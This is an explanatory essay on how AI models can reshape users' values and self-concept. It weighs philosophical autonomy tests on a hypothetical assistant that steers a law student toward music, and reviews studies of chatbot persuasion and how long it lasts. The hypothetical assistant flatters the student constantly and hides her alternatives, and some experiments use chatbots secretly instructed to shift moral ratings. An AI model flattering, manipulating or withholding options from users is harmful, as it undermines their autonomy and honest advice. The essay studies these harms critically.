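The model fits the other two versions less well. Neither argument nor praise removes an option, at least until Beth gives up her place to study law. Instead, *v* changes, and London and Heidari treat *v* as fixed, leaving changes in a person's values to later work. They distinguish *v*, which reflects well-informed and considered life plans, from the more passing preferences that people also act on. They regard a momentous choice based on preferences that diverge from *v* as a breakdown in the person's agency. This would describe Beth if the praise had swayed her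 for only a month or two. After a year, the praise may have altered her considered values themselves, and then the model has no fixed standard for judging the change.

### Choices that change the chooser

The philosopher L. A. Paul argued in a 2014 book that the usual way of deciding, imagining the outcomes and picking the best, doesn't work for some choices. Akhlaghi (2022) summarises her two main definitions in *Transformative experience and the right to revelatory autonomy*. An experience is epistemically transformative if it gives someone knowledge that they could get only by having it, like the taste of a new fruit. It is personally transformative if it changes their core preferences, values and desires. Becoming a parent is often both, and Gabriel and colleagues also give choosing a career as an example.

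*Familiar transformative experiences* (2023) argues that even a kind of experience that a person knows well can transform them, because their perspective and social environment let them appreciate parts of it that they missed before. On this view, an evening of Bach could mean something different to Beth at the conservatoire, even though she already knows what it is like to play the cello and might seem better informed than most.

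If Paul is right, asking Beth whether she is glad doesn't help much. Before the move she doesn't know what the life will be like, and afterwards she judges it by values that the life has given her. She might be equally glad if she had become a barrister. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Transformative Experience* lists as an open question whether people also lose access to what things were like before the transformation. If they do, Beth the musician can't reliably say what she cared about as a law student. Paul suggests that people facing such a choice should decide whether they want to discover who they would become.

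Akhlaghi extends this from the chooser to everyone around them. In one of his cases, Jack hopes to spend his life in his village and considers stopping his sweetheart Jill from taking up a scholarship elsewhere. Jack can't justify interfering on the grounds that university would be bad for Jill, because nobody knows that in advance, and even people who have been through something similar know only what it was like for them. Appeals to Jill's best interests or to expected utility face the same problem, and they also leave it unclear whether the interests of the present Jill or the future one should count.

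Akhlaghi argues that people have a moral right to "revelatory autonomy", the right to decide for themselves to discover how their lives will go and who they will become by making a transformative choice. He bases this right on the value of self-authorship. Other people may interfere only when something outweighs it. For example, the wrong of killing outweighs the right of someone who is curious about who they would be after a killing spree. The right is also weaker when a choice is unlikely to affect a person's core values, so talking a friend out of a first cheeseburger needs little justification.

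Even rational persuasion can violate this right. An argument may come too early or too forcefully in someone's deliberation, or whoever gives it may pose as an authority on what the choice would be like for the person choosing. So the open-argument version might still wrong Beth, even though no other test counts it as a harm. Akhlaghi writes about attempts to prevent a choice, whereas the assistant is urging Beth towards one. But a legal career would transform her too, and a year of argument against it looks like interference. Whether it wrongs her depends largely on whether she asked for the advice. According to Christ's College, Cambridge, his college when he wrote the paper, Akhlaghi grants that some solicited advice, such as factual information, can be permissible, and he doesn't claim that people should make these choices entirely alone.

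Gabriel and colleagues write that the idea may in principle affect what advice assistants can give on transformative choices, how they should present that advice, and whether the user must have asked for it. They don't propose a rule.

*Is There a Right to Revelatory Autonomy?* (2025) challenges every part of Akhlaghi's account of this right, and argues among other things that it does no better epistemically than its rivals. This objection has some force outside extreme cases like the killing spree, because an adviser judging whether something outweighs the right often has to estimate how badly the choice could turn out, and Akhlaghi criticises the rival views for requiring estimates that advisers can't make. Silver (2026), in *Don't Tell Me to Change*, appeals to the same value of self-authorship to defend a right not to undergo transformative experiences. If both rights exist, Beth has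 a claim against pressure to leave law as well as against pressure to stay. That seems reasonable, but it means an assistant can safely offer her little except facts, even when she wants its advice.

### Where the tests disagree

| Test | Open argument | Constant praise | Hidden alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endorsement (Frankfurt) | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Procedural independence (Dworkin) | Passes | Probably fails | Fails |
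| Accepted history (Christman) | Passes | Depends on Beth | Depends on Beth |
| Adaptive preference (Elster) | Passes | Passes | Fails if her ranking reverses when the options return |
| Life plans (London and Heidari) | No verdict on changed values | No verdict on changed values | Fails |
| Revelatory autonomy (Akhlaghi) | Fails if too forceful or unasked | Probably fails | Fails |

Endorsement is the only test under which the hidden-alternatives version counts as harmless whatever else is true of Beth, which is a good reason not to rely on endorsement alone. The tests are more evenly split on the praise version. This is awkward because that version is the closest to the "expert sycophants" that Gabriel and colleagues worry about.

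Some of the difficulty goes away if we separate whether the new value is Beth's own from whether she lost anything by the change. Christman's test is probably the best of these for the first question, because it allows for values having outside causes but still lets Beth object to the concealment. The life-plan condition is better for the second. A change in identity looks most clearly like self-actualisation harm when Beth would disown how it came about and it closed off a life she had good reason to want. If she would disown how it came about but lost nothing, she can complain about how the assistant treated her, though her life may have gone no worse. If open argument persuades her to give up law, and she accepts how that happened, losing law is an ordinary result of choosing something else.

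Neither half of this proposal is easy to apply. The first requires guessing what Beth would say after reading a log that real users rarely read, and the second requires guessing about lives she never led.

### Is there a true self to protect?

A more basic objection is that there may be no self to damage. The essays in Velleman's *Self to Self* share the thesis that "the self" doesn't refer to any single entity. If that is right, an assistant can't have turned Beth away from her true self, whether that self was a lawyer or a cellist. Her love of the cello came from a parent who paid for lessons and a teacher she liked, and it isn't obvious why those influences should count as her own if the assistant's doesn't.

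Most of the tests still work despite this objection, because they don't assume a hidden core. Christman's test requires only that a person can look back at how they came to care about something and accept it or not, and the life-plan condition requires only that a person has goals. The objection does rule out a cruder standard, on which any departure from the original Beth counts as damage.

*The Intercepted Self* accepts that the self is fluid. On its relational view, the harm lies in interfering with the process of becoming someone, and an assistant that anticipates a person's wants can do this in two opposite ways. It might feed their existing preferences back to them until they find it hard to notice that they want something different, which the paper calls the "essentialist self 2.0". Or it might exploit their changeability, adapting constantly to keep them engaged. The paper suggests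 that commercial incentives may favour a mixture of the two.

The idea of an essentialist self 2.0 is a useful addition because the tests above all start from a change. In another version of the example, Beth would have grown bored with law at twenty-one, but her assistant keeps finding her cases that she enjoys, so she never does. She has not changed, so she has no new desire whose history she could examine. On the relational view, she may still have been harmed, because the assistant interrupted a development that would otherwise have taken place.

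The relational reply is less helpful for deciding which influences are bad. *The Intercepted Self* accepts that some social and technological changes support well-being better than others, and asks what would make a change to someone's preferences legitimate, but doesn't answer. Relational theories of autonomy offer some help. Baumann (2008), in *Reconsidering Relational Autonomy*, distinguishes causally relational accounts, in which relationships help to produce and sustain autonomy, from constitutively relational ones, in which a person's social environment or standing is part of what autonomy is. On a causal account, an assistant that controls Beth's inbox threatens her autonomy only if it weakens her capacity to reflect and choose. On a constitutive account, she may be less autonomous just because she depends on something with that much control over what she sees, even if it never hides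 a message. A relational theorist therefore has to choose between these accounts before saying much about the three versions, and on the causal account will probably also need something like Dworkin's or Christman's test.

### When the influence also produces the endorsement

If we ask Beth to judge the change, we are asking someone the assistant helped to shape. A year of praise may give her both a taste for music and the conviction that following one's talent is the best way to live. Her second-order desires, which concern what she wants to want, then approve of her first-order ones because both have the same source. Asking whether she endorses that conviction raises the same problem, since the praise may have shaped her endorsement too. *Wolf and Christman on autonomy* (Jennings, 2000) uses the term "subjective" for theories that treat an agent's own appraisal of their desires as the final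 arbiter, and examines how Christman and the philosopher Susan Wolf try to rescue the idea of autonomy from the difficulties these theories face.

Christman tries to rescue his account by ruling out factors that inhibit self-reflection. This handles drugs and hypnosis well enough, but whether it handles a new outlook is less clear. Beth can reflect clearly and at length from within an outlook that the assistant gave her, and nothing inhibits her reflection in any ordinary sense.

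This objection rules out too much, though. Every adult judges their upbringing by standards they owe largely to that upbringing, and if this disqualified the judgement, nobody's values would be their own. A more modest requirement is that the person would still endorse the change after a full description of how they came to endorse it. A good teacher's influence usually meets this requirement. A pupil who hears that her teacher chose the novel to get her reading likes him more for it. Praise that never depended on the playing seems much more likely to lose its influence once the person praised knows this. Beth could also discuss the decision with people who disagree with the assistant, or compare it with something she wrote before the year began. None of these tests gives her a neutral standpoint, but if her judgement passes all of them, it is harder to claim that it only reflects the assistant's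 influence.

### Individualism and paternalism

The ideal of self-authorship appeals to people who already think of a life as something to author. Beth might be the eldest child in a family where the eldest takes over the law practice, and she might see this as settled and honourable, without feeling that she lacks a choice. If an assistant spends a year telling her to follow her own passion and her worldview changes as a result, the change counts as growth under the ideal of self-actualisation. Her parents would call it a loss, and they wouldn't obviously be wrong. *The Intercepted Self* notes in passing that the consistency people expect of a self is a cultural construction, so even the complaint that Beth is no longer the person she was may rely on a standard that not every culture shares.

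The best reply is that a personally fulfilling life can consist of duties that a person didn't choose. Christman's later test accommodates such lives better than Frankfurt's, because it requires only that Beth not be alienated from her place in the family, and London and Heidari let each person decide the content of their own life plan. The tests would then protect Beth whether an assistant shamed her into the family practice or out of it. This answers most of the objection, but the idea that people should be able to form, pursue and revise their own plans is also a view about how to live. Someone who thinks that children owe obedience in such matters won't accept it as neutral.

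Protecting people's development also risks becoming a way of managing it. London and Heidari discuss when one person may override another's choice for their own good. In their example, two friends are on a subway platform, and one is so deep in conversation that he steps onto the downtown train when he wants to go uptown. The other pulls him off. London and Heidari hold that such an action is justified if his friend knows what he would choose given his considered values, he is unaware of a fact that would change his choice, there is no way to tell him in time, and the burden on him is proportionate.

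A worried friend who hides Beth's letter from the conservatoire meets almost none of these conditions. The friend could talk to her instead. In the praise version, nobody knows what Beth's considered values would be without the praise, so nobody can act on them. Akhlaghi's right would also count against hiding the letter, because it protects Beth from well-meant rescue as much as from the assistant.

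But much of what would help Beth doesn't override her choices. Telling her about the combined course gives her another option, and a rule against withholding such messages restricts the company that runs the assistant rather than Beth. The paternalism objection is much stronger if Beth has read the log, knows that the praise is no guide to how well she plays, and wants it anyway because it keeps her practising. London and Heidari accept that people may choose to live below a basic threshold, for instance by working very long hours, as long as they are free to do otherwise. By that standard, taking the praise away from her would be hard to justify.

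## How can conversation with an AI change how people see themselves?

Owen took the phrase "never really a practical person" from one of his AI assistant's replies. A chatbot's remark can become part of how someone sees himself in a few ordinary steps. Owen tells the assistant something about his life, and the assistant interprets it, may store it, and describes him in its reply. He accepts the description, acts on it, and uses its words the next time he talks about himself, so the process can start again. The evidence for this loop comes mostly from studies that cover only one or two of the steps.

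El-Sayed and colleagues link features of AI models to six mechanisms of persuasion that could change how people see themselves: trust and rapport, anthropomorphism, personalisation, deception and lack of transparency, manipulative strategies, and alteration of the choice environment. The first three matter most for Owen because they can operate in a friendly conversation where nobody is trying to change him. Rapport and human-like cues probably affect how much he tells the AI and how readily he accepts its replies, while personalisation affects how the AI describes him.

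### Once round the loop

Owen spends six hours building a bookshelf, and it comes out crooked. That evening he tells the assistant that he is useless with his hands. He doesn't mention the good stool he made in the spring. What people disclose depends on their mood, but they also tend to tell more to something that feels like good company. For *AI and My Values* (Yun, Su and Wang, 2026), twenty people chatted over several weeks with "Day", a companion the researchers built on the language model Claude Sonnet 4 and instructed to talk like a good friend. The study required about 40 minutes of chat, but participants averaged 3.3 hours.

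Day also influenced what they talked about. In *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?*, Yun, Taranova and Wang (2026) interviewed 22 adults who had used Day, most of them the same people, and found that its persistent questions about feelings sometimes made them feel "pushed". Owen could break the loop here by mentioning the stool, or by keeping personal matters from the assistant, since it has little to describe if it is given only his spreadsheets.

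The system then has to draw conclusions about a person from an incomplete record. In the values study, a language model used only each participant's chats to fill in a questionnaire on their behalf and explain its answers. One man had rated his country's security and stability 5 out of 6 as a value. The model gave it a 2 because the subject had never come up in his chats. It took another man's cheap kebab lunch as a sign that he didn't much want to be wealthy.

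Such mistakes matter more when the assistant has memory. If it stores "not practical" after a remark about one bad Saturday, later replies build on that as a lasting fact about Owen. Yun and colleagues worry about this, and give the example of a profile made while someone is stressed about exams that treats the stress as a permanent trait. A longer memory could also help if it included the stool. Much depends on whether Owen can see and correct what the assistant has stored, though people may react differently to seeing it. When the researchers showed Day's users its profiles of them and its goals for each conversation, some felt empowered and others disenchanted.

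Owen is more likely to accept the description if it agrees with what he has just said. A sycophantic system can agree with self-criticism as well as offer praise, and Owen has criticised himself. An explanation can also persuade by being fluent. The man whom the model scored at 2 changed his mind after reading its reasoning, saying that it was true and he just didn't think about his country's security. A woman in the same study stood by her own score of 3 on avoiding shame, explaining that she didn't really care what other people thought of her. The model had scored her 6, partly because she had written that she existed as if she were embarrassed to exist. People who can check a description against something they already know about themselves have a fair chance of stopping the loop here.

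If Owen does accept that he isn't practical, he may start to act that way. He tells a friend that he isn't practical, and stays at home when the others help her hang a door. Psychologists have described since the early 1990s how people take on traits that they present to others. *Self-presentation of extraversion shifts all the Big Five personality traits*, a study of 89 Japanese undergraduates, reports that presenting oneself as extraverted shifted self-ratings in a flattering direction on all five standard dimensions of personality. The study wasn't about AI, but it suggests that what Owen tells his friend may reinforce the idea as much as the assistant's reply did. His friend might also challenge the idea by reminding him that he once made her a very good stool.

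A week later, Owen asks which jobs would suit someone who isn't practical. The assistant no longer has to infer that he isn't practical, because he has said so himself. The phrase looks like his own unless someone checks the log.

A toy calculation shows what decides how far this can go. Suppose Owen puts his own practicality at 60 out of 100, and each week the assistant describes him as 10 points less practical than he currently thinks. He moves a tenth of the way towards the description, so he loses one point a week. If nothing else tells him anything about himself, he is down to 8 after a year. But friends, finished shelves and old photographs also pull him back each week, by some fraction *w* of the distance he has drifted. The drift stops when the two pulls are equal:

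*w* × drift = 1 point

If *w* is 0.05, he settles 20 points down, at 40, and if *w* is 0.2, he settles 5 points down, at 55. The numbers are invented, and the result depends on the assistant always describing him as less practical than he now believes he is. If it kept rating him at 50, it would never take him below 50. Still, the same assistant moves Owen four times as far when he has few other sources of information about himself, which is a reason to expect larger effects among isolated people.

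### A diary, a friend and a chatbot

A self-narrative is the story a person uses to connect their past, present and hoped-for future. In *Knowing oneself through and with AI*, Osler (2025) says her own includes leaving a secure job in law for philosophy and trying to be a better sister. Such stories affect which experiences people notice and what they do next. People rarely compose them alone, and Osler examines what happens when a chatbot helps.

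A diary helps because writing makes people select events and put them in order. If Owen had written "useless with my hands" in a notebook that Saturday, he would have got no reply. A chatbot responds to some points and passes over others, asks questions and suggests what the events mean. Osler imagines telling the chatbot Claude about a difficult situation at work and being told she was brave to have an uncomfortable conversation. She might never have thought of it as bravery, but the reply gives her a way of judging the whole episode.

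Friends also influence how people see themselves, but they have memories of their own to draw on. Osler says that her sister would confirm that Osler is a bossy older sister, and would question her if she claimed to be a quiet one. A chatbot can question such a claim only from what it has been told or can find out elsewhere. Friends and relatives are not always the better option, though. Osler points out that families can keep repeating a person's childhood mistakes until it is hard for that person to form a more mature view of themselves, and that a malicious partner can discourage the other person from seeing themselves as capable. Someone with relatives or a partner like this might well get a fairer hearing from a chatbot.

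Osler has two seemingly opposed worries about authority. The first is "narrative deference", a term from the philosopher Eleanor Byrne, in which one person takes authority over how to tell an experience central to another person's life story. Users may defer to a chatbot because they experience it as a kind of companion and trust it as an impartial machine. The second worry is that users have too much control. What they disclose and how they prompt can train a chatbot to confirm whatever story they prefer, and in extreme cases this may help sustain a delusion.

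Owen's Saturday contains both. He supplied the verdict, so in that sense he was in control. But when the assistant agreed, he took its agreement for a second opinion, although it was based only on his own bad mood. A diary couldn't have misled him this way, because he would have known that the views in it were his own. Osler makes a philosophical argument and doesn't estimate how often this happens, but identifies a feature of chatbots that neither the diary nor the sister has.

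### A nine-minute conversation

Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *AI-exhibited Personality Traits Can Shape Human Self-concept through Conversations*, tested whether one conversation could shift people's self-concept. They recruited 110 adults in the United States online, of whom 92 completed the study, with an average age of 39. Half, chosen at random, discussed personal topics, such as what they would do if time and money were no object, while the rest discussed impersonal ones, such as why cats are so popular on the internet. Everyone talked to OpenAI's GPT-4o with its default personality. The conversations had to last between five and fifteen minutes, and averaged nine.

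Before and after, participants used a slider from 0 to 100 per cent to rate how far each of 20 traits applied to them. Twelve of the traits were positive and eight negative. The researchers also had GPT-4o rate itself on the same traits 100 times and took the averages. They then added up the gaps between the person's ratings *s* and the model's ratings *a*, with 100 per cent counted as 1:

*D* = |*s*₁ − *a*₁| + |*s*₂ − *a*₂| + … + |*s*₂₀ − *a*₂₀|

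If *D* is smaller after the conversation, the person's self-concept has moved towards the model's description of itself. In the personal group, the average *D* fell from 4.19 to 3.83, or about 1.8 percentage points per trait. In the impersonal group, it fell from 4.55 to 4.38, a change too small to distinguish from chance. The difference between the two groups' changes was statistically significant (*p* = 0.026).

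In Li and colleagues' study, the way participants saw themselves shifted slightly but fairly consistently. The shift in the personal group was 0.22 standard deviations, which is small. The effect size reported for all 92 participants was 0.51, usually called medium, but this figure compares the average shift with how much the shifts varied, so it reflects their consistency more than their size. Of the 46 people in the personal group, 33 said they hadn't noticed any change in how they saw themselves.

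Longer conversations were associated with larger shifts, but the correlation was weak (*r* = 0.245), so length accounts for about 6 per cent of the variation. Participants chose how long to stay beyond the minimum, so somebody who found the chatbot absorbing might have talked for longer and also changed more, without the extra time causing the change. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown causation.

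They also found that people in the personal group became more like one another. The average gap between two participants' self-ratings fell from 5.32 to 5.07. One would expect this if everyone had moved towards the same chatbot. The statistical test makes the result look more certain than it is, because it treats the 1,035 pairs as independent observations even though each person appears in 45 of them.

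The experiment is strong evidence that talking to a chatbot about oneself can shift self-ratings, but it doesn't test the loop in Owen's case. Only 13 of the 1,919 turns of conversation explicitly mentioned any of the traits on the scale, so participants can't have changed mainly because the chatbot told them what they were like. Li and colleagues think that people infer a chatbot's traits from how it talks and then see themselves as more like it, as they do with other people. If that is right, a chatbot can influence someone's self-concept by how it talks as well as by how it describes them.

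The shift towards GPT-4o may also have a more ordinary explanation, because the chatbot had only one personality. If GPT-4o rated itself high on good traits and low on bad ones, anyone who left the conversation feeling a little better about themselves would also have moved towards its ratings. The Japanese study of extraversion found a similar general improvement in how people saw themselves. Talking about one's dreams to an attentive listener might produce this improvement whatever the listener's personality. Repeating the experiment with a gloomy or quarrelsome chatbot would help to tell the two explanations apart.

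Participants gave their second rating straight after the conversation, and the study reports no later follow-up. Li and colleagues call the shifts short-term, but think such shifts might persist and accumulate, as some research on conversations between people suggests. They also found that people who moved closer to the chatbot enjoyed the conversation more. That enjoyment could bring users back for more of the same influence, although it is equally possible that the enjoyment caused the shift.

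### A portrait drawn from the chats

The values study lasted much longer than nine minutes. It also comes closer to the loop, because participants read a description of themselves. Before the interviews, they answered a standard 57-item questionnaire covering 19 values, such as achievement, tradition and care for nature. Each then saw a map of the topics they had discussed with Day, answers a model had written in their voice, and charts of their values.

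In one comparison, participants chose between a chart based on their own answers and one based on the model's, without knowing which was which. Fifteen preferred their own and five preferred the model's. Of those five, one had misread several questions. Another, who is Korean, said that people from her country tend to pick something in the middle and that she would answer more decisively next time. In such cases, the model's chart may have corrected inaccurate questionnaire answers without changing the participants' considered views of themselves.

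The model's answers matched people's own exactly 30 per cent of the time, and came within one point on the six-point scale 64 per cent of the time. Random answers would do so about 17 and 44 per cent of the time if people used the whole scale evenly. The portraits therefore contained information about the participants, but also many errors.

By the end, 13 of the 20 participants were convinced that AI can understand human values, and seven thought that it can have them. Some of the 13 may already have believed this, so the figure doesn't show how many people the study persuaded. Holding this belief about AI might make someone readier to accept its next description of them, but it doesn't show that they see themselves differently.

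Better evidence of change comes from what people said as they read the model's reasons. *AI Phenomenology for Understanding Human-AI Experiences Across Eras* (Yun, Taranova et al., 2026), a later paper that draws on the same interviews, reports that some participants revised their self-understanding on the spot. It calls this automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output over one's own judgement. That label may be premature in some cases. One woman had rated her care for nature at 5, and the model gave her 2. She thought this was fair in a way, because she cared a lot but did little about it. She may have given in to a confident-sounding model or learned something, and the study had no independent measure of her values to show which.

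A sample like this can show that such reactions occur and what they look like, but not how common they are. The participants were in their twenties, many were students, and the researchers found them through personal and professional networks. Even in a random sample, 5 out of 20 would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 9 to 49 per cent. Without a comparison group, nobody can say whether a portrait written by a person who had read the same chats would have been just as persuasive. The interviews also don't show whether anyone still saw themselves differently a month later.

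However, participants did not just agree with whatever they read. When the model answered personal questions in their voice, they rated answers based on their chats 4.83 out of 6 for sounding like them, and answers designed to be their opposite 2.27. Answers based on random values still got 3.70, so participants felt some recognition even when the answers were not based on their chats.

### What people gain

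The loop can also work in Owen's favour. An assistant that remembered the stool might respond to his complaint by asking what went differently this time. He might realise that he had rushed the measuring, try again, and come to think of himself as someone who is good with wood when he is patient.

Some of Day's users describe gains of this sort. One woman was struck by seeing herself from the outside, including connections between parts of her life that she hadn't noticed while chatting. A man noticed that the model's imitation of him began sentences with filler words, as he does, and decided to break the habit. Participants also felt that the system analysed them without judging them. Between the first and last surveys, their attitudes changed most on whether chatbots help people understand their own thoughts and feelings, and a quarter of them moved to the strongest level of agreement.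 People can overrate their own insight, but it would be odd to dismiss all of these reports while accepting the same participants' reports of being unsettled.

Privacy may be the larger benefit. Osler cites evidence that some people would rather tell a chatbot than a person about embarrassing or very personal matters. A seventeen-year-old who thinks she may be gay, and whose parents would throw her out for it, can't easily try the idea out on anyone she knows. She can say it to a chatbot and take it back the next day. Unlike a diary, the chatbot can also ask her questions and tell her that other people have felt the same. Osler thinks chatbots could also help lonely people, who may lose their sense of who they are when nobody responds to what they say about themselves.

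She warns that a listener can seem non-judgemental without being neutral. Models learn from text full of stereotypes, and may nudge people from marginalised groups towards the stories that the majority expects. The girl might get replies that treat her feelings as a phase. An agreeable chatbot could also confirm her first guess so warmly that she finds it awkward to change her mind. To support exploration, a system has to leave the question open for as long as she does. *InnerPond* (2026) uses several AI agents to encourage a dialogue between different sides of the same person, which might help because no single reply has to sum her up.

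Stored conversations can help as well. Osler cites the philosopher Anna Bortolan's suggestion that digital records can support people's sense of who they are during depression, when they are prone to distorted stories about themselves. A record of past moods could remind someone that earlier episodes lifted after a few weeks. But Osler also imagines someone who has kept diaries, artwork and mood logs through years of depression. Once that person starts to recover, a complete and accurate record may make it harder to form a new story about being happy.

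## How lasting are the changes AI makes to beliefs and values?

Participants in Li and colleagues' self-concept experiment rated themselves straight after a nine-minute conversation, so we don't know whether the shift wore off by the evening or lasted a year. How long it lasted matters at least as much as its size, because self-actualisation harm is supposed to build up over months.

A calculation with invented numbers shows why. Suppose each conversation with an assistant moves someone's view by 0.2 points on a 100-point scale, which is too little for them to notice. If nothing fades, 200 conversations move them 40 points. Now suppose that a tenth of whatever shift has built up fades before each new conversation. The total grows at first, but the larger it gets, the more of it fades each time, and it stops growing when the loss equals the gain:

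0.1 × total = 0.2 points

The total therefore levels off at 2 points, however many conversations follow. If only a hundredth faded each time, the person would have moved about 17 points after 200 conversations and would still be moving. The same small push can change someone's outlook or leave it almost unchanged, depending on how quickly it fades, and a single measurement straight after one conversation can't show which will happen. The calculation also assumes that every conversation pushes in the same direction, which may not be true of real ones.

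### Eight scenarios and a two-week wait

*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) makes perhaps the boldest claim about how long these changes last. The researchers studied 53 young adults recruited at the University of Hong Kong, with an average age of just under 23. Each participant rated eight short scenarios on a nine-point scale from "not immoral at all" to "extremely immoral", and also rated how much punishment the wrongdoer deserved. In one scenario, a judge takes on a criminal case although he is friends with the defendant, and in another, a father requires his son to become an airline pilot like him. The researchers chose scenarios that people in a pilot study had found moderately wrong, which left room for ratings to move either way.

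After each rating, the participant had a five-minute conversation with a chatbot, speaking aloud while it replied in text. Four of each participant's eight conversations were about the scenario, and the chatbot had hidden instructions to shift the rating. If the rating was above 5, the chatbot raised mitigating factors, such as the pressure the wrongdoer was under. If it was below 5, the chatbot raised more serious considerations, such as foreseeable harm. If it was exactly 5, the chatbot picked a direction at random. The other four conversations served as the control, and in these a second chatbot talked about neutral matters, such as whether the participant preferred cats or dogs. Participants rated each scenario again straight after the conversation, and 47 of them rated all eight once more 14 to 16 days later.

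| Average immorality rating | Before | Straight after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for a stricter view (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Chatbot argued for a more lenient view (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Unrelated conversation (47 people) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

The ratings moved in the direction the chatbot pushed and hadn't moved back two weeks later. They shifted by a point and a quarter when it pushed for stricter ratings and by half a point when it pushed for more lenient ones. In terms of Cohen's *d*, a standardised measure on which 0.8 usually counts as large, the immediate effects were 1.58 for the stricter shift and 0.83 for the lenient one. At two weeks, the lenient effect was 1.05, and the stricter effect was 2.27 according to the paper's text but 2.07 according to its abstract. The later ratings didn't differ significantly from those taken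 straight after the conversation in either direction, although the abstract describes the effects as strengthening.

A more serious problem is that each person's first rating determined which way the chatbot pushed them. People's ratings vary from day to day. Someone who gives the judge a 3 in a forgiving mood will probably give him a higher rating another time, and someone who gives him an 8 will probably give him a lower one. This regression to the mean moves ratings in the same direction the chatbot was pushing them.

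Teng and colleagues checked for this by splitting the control scenarios into those that participants first rated above 5 and those they first rated below it. Neither set moved significantly during the session, so the immediate effect looks genuine. Two weeks later, the control ratings that had started above 5 had fallen too. The ratings that the chatbot had lowered stayed where they were, which the researchers take as a sign that the persuasion lasted. But the fall in the control ratings would have narrowed the gap between the two groups, and the paper doesn't report the averages needed to tell how much of it remained. The matching comparison for stricter judgements involved about 20 people and was inconclusive.

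The control condition adds to the doubt because it was a chat about cats, which doesn't show how an undirected conversation about the judge would have affected people's views. Talking a case over with anyone might lead people to moderate an extreme first reaction, and in this design that would look like successful persuasion in both directions.

The abstract says that participants remained unaware of the persuasive intent. The evidence is that they found the two chatbots about equally likeable and convincing, but people can like a chatbot and find it convincing even when they notice it is trying to persuade them. The paper reports no question about whether participants had noticed any persuasion.

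It is also doubtful that the conversations changed what the abstract calls "foundational moral values". Participants who became less critical of the judge may care about fair trials as much as before, and have concluded only that a friendship needn't affect the verdict. If the value itself had weakened, one would expect them to think the wrongdoer deserved less punishment too, but the punishment ratings changed little and inconsistently. Teng and colleagues attribute this to the chatbot's instructions, which mentioned only immorality, and cite research that treats punishment as a separate kind of judgement. Their experiment is fairly good evidence that a short, directed conversation can change what people think of a particular act. The evidence that the change lasts two weeks is weaker, and the experiment didn't test whether anything more general changed.

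Some researchers suggest that persuasion by AI may outlast human influence, because earlier research found that conformity to other people's opinions disappears within about three days. The comparison is loose, because conforming to a group's ratings is different from hearing five minutes of argument.

### Principles that lasted and priorities that didn't

Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, avoided the problem of regression to the mean by randomly assigning each person to one of two chatbots built from OpenAI's GPT-4o. One argued from moral rules that hold whatever the consequences (deontology), and the other argued for whatever produces the most well-being overall (utilitarianism). In the first of two experiments, 124 people answered 20 moral dilemmas alone. A week later they discussed the same dilemmas with their assigned chatbot, giving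 a fresh answer after each discussion, and two weeks after that they answered alone again. The researchers used the pattern of answers to estimate separately how far each person leaned towards rules and towards consequences.

Each chatbot strengthened the leaning it argued for and left the other roughly unchanged. After the discussions, the two groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations in their leaning towards rules and 0.98 in their leaning towards consequences. Two weeks later, the differences were 0.53 and 0.73. On this rough measure, about three-fifths of the gap on rules and three-quarters of the gap on consequences remained. The phrase "only slight decay" in the abstract seems to understate how much the gap on rules shrank.

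The result of Lyu and colleagues' first experiment comes closer to a change of values than Teng and colleagues' result, because the shift was in how participants reasoned across 20 cases. But participants saw the same 20 cases each time, so they may have remembered their conclusion about each one without adopting any principle. The second experiment provides some evidence against this, because Lyu and colleagues report that the shifts carried over into how people evaluated contentious social policies. The first experiment also had no group without a chatbot, so it shows that the two chatbots made people's views diverge, but not what those views would have been without a chatbot.

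*Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026) measured values more broadly and got a different result. Its 200 American participants wrote advice on three real dilemmas, such as whether to take a better-paid job in another city when one's partner likes where they live now. After writing each piece of advice, they answered a third of a 57-item values questionnaire of the same kind that Yun and colleagues used. Before writing the second piece, 150 of them discussed the dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which the researchers had instructed to help people reason without recommending anything or advocating any value. The other 50 read a fixed, AI-written text that set out the considerations already present in the dilemma.

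Afterwards, the people who had a conversation gave more weight to personal aims relative to social ones than the readers did, by 0.31 to 0.43 points on a six-point scale. Most of the difference came from self-enhancement, the group of values that includes power and achievement. All three models had a similar effect, although the conversations weren't meant to persuade anyone. The difference almost disappeared after everyone spent about six minutes advising on a third dilemma without AI.

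Rahman and colleagues distinguish a person's underlying ranking of values, which usually changes over years, from the priorities active during a particular judgement. A conversation about a job offer may make someone focus on ambition until they turn to the next problem. On this view, much of the apparent change in values straight after a conversation is a temporary change of focus.

Two explanations could reconcile this with the moral experiments. Deliberate persuasion may have lasting effects that a balanced conversation doesn't, or people may keep their verdict on a particular case while their general values return to what they were. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to measure people's general values after they talk with a persuasive chatbot.

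A shift that lasts ten minutes can still have permanent effects. If someone accepts the job in the other city while ambition matters most to them, the move will outlast the shift. Someone who consults an assistant before every large decision might make each one in that frame of mind, even though the shifts don't accumulate between conversations. The opening calculation leaves this possibility out because it covers only the person's views and not their choices.

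### One month later, and ten

Studies of political persuasion have used larger samples and followed participants for longer. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), British adults rated their agreement with political statements before and after a conversation with an AI that argued for those statements. A month later, 36 to 42 per cent of GPT-4o's immediate effect remained.

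The longest follow-up is in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which compared AI systems with human persuaders, including champion debaters, in almost 19,000 conversations. In the first study, AI moved people's agreement with a policy by 12.9 points on a 100-point scale, compared with people who had chatted about something unrelated to politics. After five to ten months (median ten), the effect had fallen to 1.9 points, about 15 per cent of its original size.

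Together, the two results suggest that fading slows down. If about 60 per cent of a shift vanished every month, almost nothing would be left after ten months, rather than 15 per cent. This inference is rough because the studies differed in their models and issues. But it matters for the calculation at the start of this section, which assumed that all of the shift keeps fading at a steady rate. If 15 per cent of each 0.2-point shift were permanent, 200 conversations would produce a lasting shift of 6 points.

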